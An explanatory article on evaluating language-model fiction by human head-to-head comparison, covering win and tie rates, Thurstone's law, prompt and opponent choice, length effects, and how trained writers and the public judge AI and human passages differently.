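# Human head-to-head comparison of stories written by language models: win, tie and loss rates, reader agreement and what the results can show

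## What a head-to-head comparison of stories is

A head-to-head comparison is a method for judging how well language models write fiction. A language model is a program that produces text in answer to a written request, called a prompt. Researchers give two models the same prompt, show a person both stories and ask which is better. They repeat this over many prompts, usually with several people, and add up the answers. Papers tend to report a win rate, the percentage of comparisons that one model's stories won. The same method can compare two versions of one model or two ways of instructing it.

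### Why stories have no answer key

A program can check the answer to an arithmetic question, but not the quality of a story. *Agents' Room* (Huot, Amplayo and colleagues, 2024) presents a collection of story prompts. One asks for about 2,500 words on a woman who tours with her food truck and comes home to a ghost with business advice. The story should not be scary, and the woman should eventually accept the help. A program can count the words and check that there is a ghost, but an enormous number of different stories would pass both checks, and many of them would be dull.

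A story can contain the hero, phrase and ending that a prompt requests and still pace them badly, which a check of explicit requirements can miss. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026) examined 180 pairs of stories in which both stories met the same share of the prompt's explicit requirements. The same model wrote both stories in a pair, one after receiving the whole prompt at once and the other after receiving the requirements one by one. Language models acting as judges scored the stories from complete prompts 0.24 points higher for structure, on a scale from 1 to 5.

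Another shortcut is to count the words that the model's story shares with a story a person wrote to the same prompt. This works poorly, since two good stories may have almost no wording in common. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, call such measures mostly uninformative for open-ended writing. That leaves human judgement, which Huot and colleagues describe as the usual gold standard, though also expensive, slow and subjective. Even test sets with "correct" answers are based on people's preferences. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, built a test for automatic judges from 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories, where the "correct" story in each pair is the one that people preferred.

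### From prompt to vote

The basic unit is a pair of stories written to the same prompt and shown together. Sharing a prompt keeps the comparison fair, because some premises make for better stories than others, whoever writes them. A reader is a person who judges pairs (papers also say rater, annotator or evaluator), and a vote is one reader's answer to one question about one pair. If three readers each answer two questions about a pair, that pair yields six votes.

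Suppose model A wrote one story and model B the other. A vote for A's story is a win for A and a loss for B. If the reader judges the stories equal, the vote is a tie. Some studies allow no ties and make the reader pick a story, which is called a forced choice. Others offer more options. In a small comparison of 30 pairs by Singh and colleagues, the reader could call either story clearly or slightly better, or declare a tie. The reader judged each pair once for how well the stories followed the instructions and once for overall quality. Researchers then calculate win, tie and loss rates, which are the shares of votes, or of pairs, that went each way.

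A vote measures only what readers were asked to judge. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026) collected 1,200 votes on 120 pairs of story continuations. Readers first saw how a human author had continued the story, then picked the continuation in the pair that came closest to the human one in its effect on a reader. A continuation could therefore win without being the better piece of writing.

### Why researchers compare instead of scoring

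The alternative is to show each story alone and ask for a score from 1 to 5. Rating scales like this have been the most common choice. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a count in which 82 of 147 studies used them. Scores are more practical when there are many systems. In *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022), Chhun, Colombo and colleagues had eleven stories for every prompt, ten from story-writing systems and one from a person. A reader can score each story once, for a total of eleven scores, while comparing every pair would take 55 comparisons. The researchers chose scores because putting so many stories in order would have been tedious.

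People do not share a scale. Three readers of one human-written story in that data set gave it 5, 2 and 4 for relevance to the prompt, and 1, 3 and 4 for complexity. They may have seen different things in the story, or one person's 2 may be another's 4, and the scores alone can't show which. A comparison removes part of this problem, because a strict reader who would give two stories a 2 and a 3 and a generous reader who would give them a 4 and a 5 would both choose the second story. A five-point scale is also coarse, so a reader may give two competent stories a 4 while clearly preferring one of them.

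Karpinska and colleagues found that seeing stories side by side can change how readers score them. They asked crowd workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to score stories by people and by GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose stories were plainly worse. When workers saw only one type of story, the average scores hardly differed. On one day, the human stories averaged 3.46 for relevance and GPT-2's averaged 3.44. When other workers saw a human story and a GPT-2 story together, the averages were 3.49 and 2.70. These workers still gave scores instead of choosing the better story, so the experiment supports showing stories side by side more than it supports voting. Three English teachers could tell the two types apart without seeing them together, but they said they needed 10 to 20 stories to get used to the scale.

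Head-to-head comparison is popular, but there is little direct evidence that people agree more when they compare stories than when they score them. *EvolvR* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed scores collected by Chhun and colleagues, measuring agreement on the scores themselves and on the differences between the scores of two stories. Agreement was higher on the differences for five of the six criteria. For coherence it rose from 0.484 to 0.590, but for empathy and engagement the gain was only 0.008, and for complexity agreement fell slightly. Nobody in that analysis was asked to choose between two stories. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) tested the two methods side by side, with experts judging paintings. The experts agreed more when they compared, on every quality they judged, and the gain was largest for overall quality. It is a reasonable guess that the same holds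 for fiction.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments on tasks from guessing distances between cities to rating advertising taglines. In all seven, people who compared items made fewer errors, or disagreed less, than people who gave numbers, but the gain varied greatly. Comparing cut the error rate for city distances from 46% to 17%. For taglines, the task closest to judging stories, disagreement fell only from 31% to 29%. Each comparison also carries less information than a number, because it records which item is ahead but not by how much. Shah and colleagues conclude that comparing is better only when its noise is low enough to make up for this.

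The most pointed objection comes from school examinations, where the same method is called comparative judgement. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher took 150 pupils' essays that 17 examiners had marked in the ordinary way and turned the marks into artificial votes. In each pair, the essay that a given examiner had marked higher "won". These artificial votes predicted the pupils' other English grades about as well as real comparisons did. The benefit therefore seems to come from having many judgements per essay and from statistics that adjust for strict and lenient examiners, and much less from comparison being more accurate in itself. Comparing two essays took about 3.5 minutes, against an estimated 7 minutes to mark one. The time saved would probably be smaller in a study of stories, since giving a score from 1 to 5 needs no detailed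 mark scheme.

Comparing stories has modest advantages over scoring them. It cancels differences in readers' strictness without extra work and records preferences between stories that would get the same score on a five-point scale. With enough readers and some adjustment for strictness, scores can provide much of the same information. Singh and colleagues had three readers score 100 stories, and the readers' agreement on the scores was barely above chance for originality and low for everything else. But when the researchers averaged the scores and compared the two stories in each of the 50 pairs, the story from the complete prompt scored higher on structure in 35 pairs and lower in 10.

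A head-to-head comparison shows which of two stories readers prefer, but both may be poor. In the scores from Chhun and colleagues, the best of ten systems averaged 2.73 over all six criteria, while the human stories, written by ordinary Reddit users, averaged 3.76. Had readers only compared the systems with one another, the best one would have had a high win rate, and the results would not have shown that it trailed the human writers by about a point. Researchers can collect both scores and preferences. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of open-ended prompts, gathered 18,750 scores from 1 to 5 and 12,500 preferences between pairs of answers. A simpler remedy is to include a human story in the comparison.

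### Where the method comes from

Psychologists were comparing things in pairs long before there were computers to write stories. In 1913 Barrett, in *The Order of Merit Method and the Method of Paired Comparisons*, had people judge weights, samples of handwriting and the truth of propositions, once by ranking the whole series and once pair by pair. The two orders were almost identical, with an average correlation of 0.987, and Barrett preferred ranking because it was less work. (Ranking a dozen handwriting samples on a table is of course easier than ranking a dozen stories.)

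The theory dates from 1927, when the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, explained how to get measurements out of such choices. Thurstone assumed that the excellence a person perceives in a specimen varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value. On each occasion the person picks whichever specimen seems better at that moment. If two specimens are nearly equal, the choices split almost evenly; the further apart they are, the more lopsided the split. The split therefore gives the distance. In the simplest version of the law,

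S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 × x₁₂

where S₁ and S₂ are the typical values of the two specimens, and x₁₂ is the point on a standard normal curve that has the observed share of choices for specimen 1 below it. The unit is the spread of a single specimen's perceived excellence. An even split gives x₁₂ = 0 and no distance. A split of 75 to 25 gives x₁₂ = 0.67 and a distance of about 0.95.

The zero point in Thurstone's law is arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every story's score changes nothing, so the scores can't show absolute quality. The law also made no provision for "equal" judgements, so judges had to choose one story or the other. Thurstone named English composition as one possible use, but was less sure about applying the law to a group of judges than to a single judge. Thurstone thought it would work for a group unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular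 elements", as readers of fiction can be.

Examination researchers still use this method. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, asked examiners to choose the better of two essays and told them that gut instinct was fine. The method has also become a standard way to rank chatbots. A member of the public types a prompt, sees answers from two models and votes for one or calls a tie. AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* data set contains 128,287 such comparisons and records a loss as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win as 1. The Bradley-Terry model, a close relative of Thurstone's law, can rank many systems at once from such votes.

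### An invented data set

The following votes are invented, as are models A and B. They are used as a worked example throughout because real studies seldom show every effect at once.

Models A and B each write one story for each of 50 prompts, which makes 50 pairs. The same three readers judge every pair, and each votes for A's story, B's story or a tie (T), which gives 150 votes in total. The table groups the pairs by the votes they received. For example, AAB means that two readers preferred A's story and one preferred B's. The order of the letters doesn't matter.

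| Votes on the pair | Pairs | Votes for A | Ties | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 8 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AAT | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| AAB | 9 | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| ATB | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| TTT | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| ATT | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| BTT | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| ABB | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| BBT | 7 | 0 | 7 | 14 |
| BBB | 5 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 50 | 66 | 30 | 54 |

A published win rate summarizes a table like this in one number. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, cites a win rate of 75.36% over baseline methods for stories from the BookWorld system. To interpret such a figure, a reader needs to know which stories were compared, who judged them and how the results were counted.

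The result of a comparison depends partly on which stories are used, and researchers do not always choose typical ones. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* used pairs for which a language model had predicted a gap of at least 20 points between the two continuations, so the votes on them cannot show which method people prefer in general. The result also depends on who reads the stories. In 19 of the 50 invented pairs, one reader voted for A's story and another voted for B's, so a study with only one of those readers could have come out differently. The treatment of ties also affects the reported win rate. A wins 44% of all 150 votes, but 55% of the 120 that remain when ties are dropped.

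## Choosing the prompts and the stories to compare

Readers see only a small sample of what two models can write. Before readers vote, researchers choose the prompts, the number of stories each model writes and the models' settings. Each choice can change the win rate.

### Where the prompts come from

A common source of prompts is r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where members post story ideas and others reply with stories. *STORYTELLER* (2025), which presents a system that plans a plot before writing it, used 200 random prompts from an archive of the forum. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested whether models trained to reason at length before answering write deeper stories. The researchers used only 20 prompts but chose them with more care, taking 15 from Reddit and 5 from Reedsy, a website for writers. The Reddit prompts all date from after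 the known training cutoffs of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, so neither model should have seen the stories people wrote in reply. The researchers then ranked the candidates by upvotes and filtered them by hand.

Premises with a clever hook probably get more upvotes, and a model that does well with those may do worse with a quiet scene. *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (2026) deliberately covered both. One of its topics was an advanced AI that begins to shut itself down for good, and another was a lone worker in a Japanese convenience store at 3 a.m. But it had only three topics, so there was only one example of each kind of premise.

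Language models can write the prompts too. *CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) used 50 prompts, all written by GPT-5, and *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) used some prompts by leading models alongside prompts from three existing tests. This takes little work, but the prompts may be as alike as the stories that models write. The two studies also set very different tasks. One task in *CREATIVEINSTRUCT* was a five-sentence story about being the only person who remembers yesterday. One in *Rubric Curriculum RL* was a 1,000-word story, almost all internal monologue, about a reformed hacker who spots a weak phone lock on a first date. A model could easily be better at one and worse at the other.

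### How many prompts, and how many stories for each

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so it writes a different story each time it gets the same prompt. Readers judging a pair therefore compare one of the many stories model A could have written with one of the many model B could have written.

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, with 10 wordings of the request and 100 repeats of each, and scored the answers automatically. The choice of model accounted for 41% of the variation in originality and the wording for 36%. Another 12% arose because some wordings suited some models better than others, and the remaining 11% came from repeating the same request to the same model. Repeats accounted for 34% of the variation in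 the number of ideas. These percentages won't carry over to stories, because listing uses for a bottle is a very different task and ten wordings of one request are not ten premises, but the same sources of variation will be present. Even when two models share a prompt, it may suit one better than the other, and either story may be unusually good for the model that wrote it.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates these two kinds of noise for tests with right answers, and the same arithmetic works for stories. Let p be the chance that A wins on a particular prompt if both models write fresh stories. With n prompts and k fresh pairs per prompt, the variance of A's measured win rate is

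(V₁ + V₂ / k) / n

where V₁ is the variance of p from prompt to prompt and V₂ is the average of p(1 − p), the variance that comes from drawing particular stories. The square root gives the typical error. More pairs per prompt reduce only V₂, while more prompts reduce both.

Suppose A wins 80% of the time on half of all possible prompts and 40% on the other half, so its true win rate is 60%. Then V₁ is 0.04 and V₂ is 0.20. Suppose also that there are enough readers to settle every pair beyond doubt.

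| Design | Pairs to read | Typical error in A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 prompts, one pair each | 20 | 11.0 points |
| 20 prompts, five pairs each | 100 | 6.3 points |
| 20 prompts, unlimited pairs | unlimited | 4.5 points |
| 100 prompts, one pair each | 100 | 4.9 points |

In the first design, the readers know which story is better in all 20 pairs, but the win rate is still typically 11 points away from the rate the models would show over many more pairs. Hiring more readers can't reduce that error, because it comes from having so few pairs of stories. In the invented data set from the previous section, all three readers preferred A's story in 8 of the 50 pairs. Thirty more readers might confirm those eight results, but we would need new stories to find out whether A would win on those prompts again.

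The study of psychological depth used 20 prompts, with one story from each model per prompt. Seven readers compared GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has no comparable reasoning training. Each comparison therefore had 140 overall votes but only 20 pairs of stories. GPT-5 got 60.0% of the votes and DeepSeek-R1 got 42.9%, and the uncertainty intervals around both figures include 50%. Automatic judging has the same limit. In one test that Motwani and colleagues used, each model writes two stories for each of 20 prompts, and a language model judges each of the 40 pairs seven times, which gives 280 judgements but no additional pairs.

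Wang found that on tests with right answers, variation between answers to the same question usually added more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each question therefore helped a lot. On a set of 164 programming problems, it cut the typical error in the gap between two models from about 4 points to 1 or 2. Generating and checking another program takes very little effort, but people have to read every extra story. A second pair of stories for an old prompt takes as long to read as a first pair for a new one, and the table shows that the new prompt is more useful. Several stories per prompt make sense when researchers want to know which prompts suit which model, or whether a model repeats itself.

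### Who picks the stories, and with which settings

When a model writes more stories than readers will see, researchers have to choose which ones to show. Sahu and colleagues generated ten stories per prompt from each system and drew five at random. Picking the best story instead can be enough to produce a win. Motwani and colleagues had models write several stories for a prompt, compare them in pairs and keep the one that won most often. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, preferred the selected stories to unselected ones more than half the time, even when each was chosen from only two, and the advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from. A researcher who compares a new model's best story out of ten with the opponent's first attempt could therefore report a win for a model that is no better. If picking the best story is part of the product, the opponent should get the same number of attempts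 and the same selection method.

Dropping bad stories is a subtler form of selection. Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, left out a model that could not write coherent stories or keep to the word limit. Excluding a whole model is harmless if researchers report it. Regenerating only one model's failed stories without saying so can mislead readers, because someone using that model would have got the failures too.

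The main setting is temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. At 0 the model always picks the most likely next piece of text. Haase and colleagues left every model at its default, reasoning that the same temperature affects different models differently and that most people use the defaults. *STORYTELLER* ran its open models at 0. One of them, Qwen2-72B, repeated whole paragraphs, and the paper attributes the model's low scores to this repetition. Temperature 0 often causes such loops, so the setting may partly explain the model's defeat.

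With reasoning models, evaluators also have to choose how much reasoning to allow. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, GPT-5's share of the votes against GPT-4o rose from 60.0% to 62.9% when GPT-5 did about one and a half times as much reasoning. With only 20 pairs per setting, that 2.9-point gap could easily be due to chance.

### Choosing the opponent

Motwani and colleagues wanted to improve a model's fiction without human feedback or help from a stronger model. They started with Qwen3-4B, a small open model with about four billion parameters. It wrote several stories for each prompt, a frozen copy of it compared them in pairs, and training rewarded the stories that won. At first the copy judged only how well each story fitted the prompt. Every 100 training steps the researchers added another criterion, such as plot coherence or depth of character,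 until there were 13. The newest criterion always carried half the weight, to make it harder for the model to exploit a fixed scoring scheme.

Three readers, all native English speakers with professional experience related to creative writing, then each judged 500 pairs of stories. Each pair contained one story from the trained model and one from the untrained Qwen3-4B, shown in random order without the models' names. The readers answered seven questions about each pair.

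| Question | Trained model's win rate |
|---|---|
| Better story overall | 70.5% |
| More creative | 66.5% |
| Better developed characters and world | 66.3% |
| More interesting and original | 66.1% |
| Better plot | 66.1% |
| Follows the prompt better | 65.0% |
| More coherent | 61.5% |

The overall figure is higher than any of the others. This may be because readers added up small advantages, so a story slightly ahead on several questions won clearly overall. They may also have liked something that no question covered.

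The starting model is the right comparison for testing whether the training worked. The two models have the same size, design and earlier training, so a consistent difference between their stories must come from the new training. As in any head-to-head comparison, though, both models' stories may be poor.

Motwani and colleagues also compared the trained model's stories with those of larger untrained models, using GPT-5.2 as the judge instead of human readers. The trained model won 40.0% of comparisons with Qwen3-8B, which has about twice as many parameters, and 27.9% with Qwen3-14B, which has about three and a half times as many. Before training, the 4B model had won only 12.1% and 1.8% respectively. Training therefore closed much of the gap, but GPT-5.2 still judged the larger models' stories to be better. None of the models compared was close to the most capable models of 2026.

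Win rates against different opponents are hard to compare. With the same automatic judge, the trained 4B model won 73.9% of comparisons against its own starting model, and a 14B model trained in the same way won 75.2% against its own. But the 14B starting model beat the 4B starting model in about 98% of comparisons, so the nearly equal win rates came from stories of very different quality.

The best model to compare against depends on what the researchers want to know. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 were built from the same base model and differ mainly in R1's reasoning training, so comparing them gives some evidence about the effect of that training, though other differences remain. GPT-5 and GPT-4o probably differ in their data and design as well, so comparing them can show a user which one to pick, but not why its stories are better.

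Studies of many models often compare each one with a single fixed opponent, called an anchor, to reduce the number of comparisons. If the anchor is so weak that every model beats it, or so strong that none does, the results barely separate the models. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), which examined automatic judging, found that a poor anchor can waste a substantial part of the comparisons. It recommends comparing every pair when there are up to three models and no natural anchor. A newly trained model can serve as the anchor, but the results then can't show how the other models compare with one another. In *STORYTELLER*, for example, human readers preferred the new system to GPT-4o in 91% of comparisons and to LongWriter-llama3.1-8b in 79%, but this doesn't show that they would have preferred LongWriter's stories to GPT-4o's.

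Researchers can also add a deliberately worse opponent. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had one model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality, and practising lawyers picked the one intended to be better in about 67% of comparisons. A few such pairs in a study of stories would show the win rate that a deliberate difference in quality produces with those readers, which would make the main result easier to interpret.

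### Length and other surface features

In the Reddit pairs that Fein and colleagues first collected, the longer story was preferred 65.25% of the time, so they removed pairs until length no longer favoured either side. *STORYTELLER* did not control for length. Its system's stories averaged 7,594 words and GPT-4o's averaged 1,076, even though the system also used GPT-4o to write. The 91% win rate could come from better planning, from stories seven times as long, or from both. The comparison with DOC v2, another planning system, is better evidence because its stories were similar in length, averaging 7,323 words, and STORYTELLER still won 82% of the time. Length alone was not enough to win, because Qwen2-72B's stories averaged 5,173 words and an automatic judge put them well below GPT-4o's.

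The simplest way to match lengths beforehand is to put a word limit in the prompt and check that the models obey it. *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* asked for 350 to 450 words. Its 12 stories averaged 408 words, though the longest ran to 470, and length did not differ significantly between tones. Other surface features can still vary when length is matched. In this study, the stories in a clinical tone needed about a ninth-grade reading level in the American school system, while those in a melancholic tone needed a level between sixth and seventh grade.

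Truncating long stories is a cruder method. One of the automatic tests in *Rubric Curriculum RL* cuts every text to 4,000 characters (roughly 700 words) before comparing it with another, so a 1,000-word story loses its ending. The judge is instructed not to penalize this, but it can't give credit for a good ending that was cut.

For the human comparison, Motwani and colleagues checked afterwards whether length had an effect. They compared the trained model's win rates for longer and shorter stories and got z = −1.01, where z is the difference divided by its standard error (the typical size of a difference due to chance). This is not significant by the usual convention, because it lies between −1.96 and 1.96. They took it as confirmation that readers did not systematically prefer longer or shorter stories.

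That is too strong, since a non-significant test can also mean that the study was too small to detect the effect. If the 500 pairs split into equal halves, each with a win rate of about 70%, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points. If the minus sign means that longer stories did worse, the best estimate is that they won about 4 points less often, but the data would be compatible with anything from 12 points less to 4 points more. To rule out a length effect that matters, researchers would need to decide how large an effect they would care about and show that every effect in the range is smaller.

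The paper refers to longer and shorter outputs of the trained model, which could mean longer than the rival story or longer than the model's other stories. If it means the model's other stories, the test could miss a bias toward length that helped the model in every pair because its stories were always longer than the rival's. In one pair that the paper prints in full, the prompt asked for 1,000 words, and the trained model's story has 1,014 words while the other has 1,042, so the trained model had no length advantage there.

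A test of length also doesn't measure the effect of other features. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, the feature most closely related to readers' preferences was average sentence length, with a correlation of −0.59 across pairs. Stories with shorter sentences than their rivals tended to get more votes. The correlation can't show whether readers found short sentences easier or the better stories just happened to have them.

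The same uncertainty makes it risky to routinely remove the effect of length. Suppose model A writes longer stories because it gives a character time to change her mind, and readers like that. Length is then part of what makes A's stories better, and a statistical adjustment for it would remove some of the real difference. Keeping only pairs of equal length has a similar problem. If A usually writes 1,500 words and B usually writes 800, the equal pairs will mostly contain unusually short stories from A and unusually long ones from B, so they won't represent either model's typical work.

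When the prompt sets a length, matching the stories by length does little harm, because both models had the same task and a story that ignores the limit has failed at part of it. When the prompt leaves length open, it is better to report both the win rate for the stories as written and a win rate that controls for length. The first measures which stories people prefer, and the second estimates roughly how much of that preference would remain if the stories were equally long. If the two rates differ widely, it is worth reading the longer stories to see what the extra words contribute.

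### What single pairs cannot reveal

A model might answer every prompt about the sea with the same story about a lighthouse keeper who finds a letter. If the story is good, the model could win every comparison. Someone who asked it for five stories would be disappointed, but a reader who sees one story per prompt can't tell that the other four would be the same.

Sahu and colleagues therefore showed readers sets of stories. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to switch, at suitable points in a text, into the looser and more varied style of a model that has not had the usual finishing training. For each of the 50 prompts, readers saw five stories from this model next to five from the ordinary version, and chose which set was more creative, which was more diverse and which was of higher quality. For the prompt about remembering yesterday, at least four of the ordinary model's five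 stories began with the narrator waking "to an eerie silence". Each opening is passable by itself, and readers can notice the repetition only when they see the stories together.

The new model won 70.3% of the votes on creativity, a significant result, and 57.4% on diversity, which was not marked as significant. Neither percentage is possible with exactly 50 votes, so the paper's stated sample size of 50 must refer to something else, perhaps the prompts. The researchers dropped the question about quality because the three readers agreed less than chance would predict on the 14 prompts they all judged. The votes therefore don't show which model's stories were better, and more varied stories can be worse. An automatic judge gave the new model's stories 3.39 out of 5 for relevance, against 3.99 for the ordinary model's. Readers might have preferred the ordinary model if they had compared one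 story from each, but nobody ran that comparison.

Thennal and Hatzel measured repetition without asking about quality. They took 44 Reddit prompts, each with two human stories of 200 to 300 words, and had ten models write two stories for each prompt. Readers saw three stories written for the same prompt, one of them a reference, and decided which of the other two had a plot closer to the reference's. Two readers judged each of the 100 triplets.

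When one model had written the reference and the candidates came from a different model and a person, readers judged the model's story closer to the reference 91.1% of the time. When the reference and one candidate came from the same model, they chose that candidate over the human story every time, but there were only seven such triplets. Even when a person had written the reference, readers found a model's story closer than another person's in 72.7% of votes, on 11 triplets. The researchers then extended the analysis to all ten models with an automatic method that had agreed with the readers 82% of the time. For most models, a story was closer to another by the same model than to a rival candidate in 80% to 90% of cases, compared with 30.8% for human stories.

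That last contrast is a little unfair to the models, because each model was compared with itself, while the two human stories came from different people. One person writing twice to the same prompt might be repetitive too. The 91.1% figure comes from comparing different models, so it does not have this problem, and it suggests that much of the sameness is common to all of them.

Changing a model's settings is unlikely to stop it from repeating itself. Thennal and Hatzel varied the temperature for three versions of a small model, and this made an appreciable difference only to the version with the least finishing training. They also showed models all the earlier stories and asked for something as different as possible, but the results still resembled one another far more than they resembled human stories. To detect repetition, a study has to show the same reader several stories by the same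 model. It could do this for about ten prompts, adding a separate question about variety, and use single pairs for the rest.

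## Choosing the readers: the public, students or trained writers

Two groups of readers can judge the same texts and reach opposite results. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared short literary passages by people with passages that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote from a prompt. Trained writers picked GPT-4o's passage as better written 19% of the time, while the public picked it 62% of the time. Researchers therefore need to decide whose preference they want to measure before they recruit readers.

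### What each kind of panel costs and measures

The cheapest readers are members of the public who sign up for paid online studies. For *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) recruited readers through Prolific, a website that supplies such participants, and paid them £8.12 an hour. The average reader spent about 22 minutes on five pairs, so each pair cost about 60 pence per reader. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid trained writers $75 to judge the quality of ten pairs of similar length, which is $7.50 a pair, or roughly ten times as much. Trained readers are also harder to find, and Chakrabarty's study had 28 of them, compared with 516 members of the public.

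Students fall between the public and trained writers, depending on what they study. Business students are close to a public panel with a narrow age range, while literature students have practice explaining why a story works. The word "expert" also covers a wide range of experience. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) used two experts, both psychology graduate students with some experience of creative writing. Nearly all the trained readers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues had published work in literary magazines.

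A public panel estimates how much people in general like a story, which matters to a company selling bedtime stories, while a panel of writers estimates trained judgement, which matters more to a magazine editor. Neither panel is right by default. Trained readers notice things that other people miss, such as a stale metaphor or a last line that explains what the story has already shown. Klinge and colleagues add that people often like a story because it is familiar and easy to take in, so liking is a poor guide to artistic value. But most people read fiction for enjoyment, and writers' training gives them tastes that other readers need not share.

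Both panels are also narrower than their names suggest. Of the 28 trained readers, 27 had completed or were taking a Master of Fine Arts, the usual American degree in creative writing. All were 25 to 35 years old and lived in the United States. They can represent young American literary writers, but probably not romance novelists or critics in other countries. The general readers had a degree, came from the United States or Britain, and had had all their previous work on Prolific accepted. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe them as generally representative of people who buy books, but none of these criteria concerns reading fiction.

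### One experiment with two panels

Chakrabarty and colleagues had trained writers and language models imitate 50 well-known authors, from Virginia Woolf to Sally Rooney. For each author, they provided 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed summary of a passage from one of the author's books. Three trained writers per author each wrote a new version of the passage in that style, in up to 450 words and with no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions.

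The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on the complete works of 30 of the authors, making a separate model for each. They bought the books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o summarize each passage. They trained each model to turn the summaries back into the author's text. The training data excluded the passage the model would later have to write. Each fine-tuned model wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with all three human versions.

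Readers saw one human and one AI passage, without knowing which was which, and had to choose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to it in style. The trained readers were the 28 people who had written the human passages, though nobody judged their own work. Three of them and about 20 general readers judged each pair on each question. Trained readers cast 1,440 of the 10,920 votes.

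The paper gives its main results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a passage that wins 75% of the time has odds of 3. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. Here it divides the odds that readers choose the AI passage by the odds that they choose the human one. If p is the AI's win rate,

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

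An odds ratio of 1 means an even split, and a ratio above 1 favours the AI. The ratio is the square of the AI's wins per loss, so it looks more extreme than the votes. After fine-tuning, the general readers' odds ratio for quality was 5.42, which corresponds to a win rate of 70%, or about 2.3 AI wins for every human win. Reading 5.42 as the number of AI wins per human win would wrongly give a win rate of 84%.

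| Question and type of AI text | Trained readers: odds ratio | Trained readers: AI win rate | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: AI win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompting alone | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Better written, after fine-tuning | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Closer in style, prompting alone | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Closer in style, after fine-tuning | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

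With prompting alone, trained readers preferred the human passages on both questions, while general readers thought the AI passages were better written. On quality, the AI passages received an average of 27% of the trained readers' votes. GPT-4o and Gemini each received 19%, while Claude received 43%, with an uncertainty interval that includes 50%. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages, though the trained readers' preference on quality was modest, with an interval from 52% to 64%.

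In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) studied the reasons readers gave in the same experiment, which included 131 general readers. The general readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and emotional impact, and often said one passage was easier to follow. The trained readers discussed narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure.

One passage, in the style of Tony Tulathimutte, is about a man called Kant who agonizes over an email in which he comes out as gay, then gets only mild, friendly replies. GPT-4o, working from the prompt, compared the following weeks to an overcooked noodle and ended by explaining that Kant's story had no villain and no fight. All three trained readers preferred the human version, and two of them objected to the noodle comparison. But all three preferred the fine-tuned model's version to the same human passage.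 They praised the AI version's distinctive voice, and one now found the human passage distant and expository.

### Clichés and text that sounds like a machine

Trained readers may have preferred the fine-tuned passages because fine-tuning removed habits that mark a text as machine-written. Pangram, a program that estimates the likelihood that AI wrote a text, flagged 97% of the prompted AI passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues also measured the density of clichés in each passage. A language model listed possible clichés, two of the researchers separately marked the real ones, and the team counted only the phrases that both had marked.

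When models were only prompted, trained readers tended to reject passages with high Pangram scores, and clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between score and rejection. After fine-tuning, the link weakened and clichés accounted for only 1.3% of it, which is indistinguishable from zero. General readers did not mark down passages with high scores in either case.

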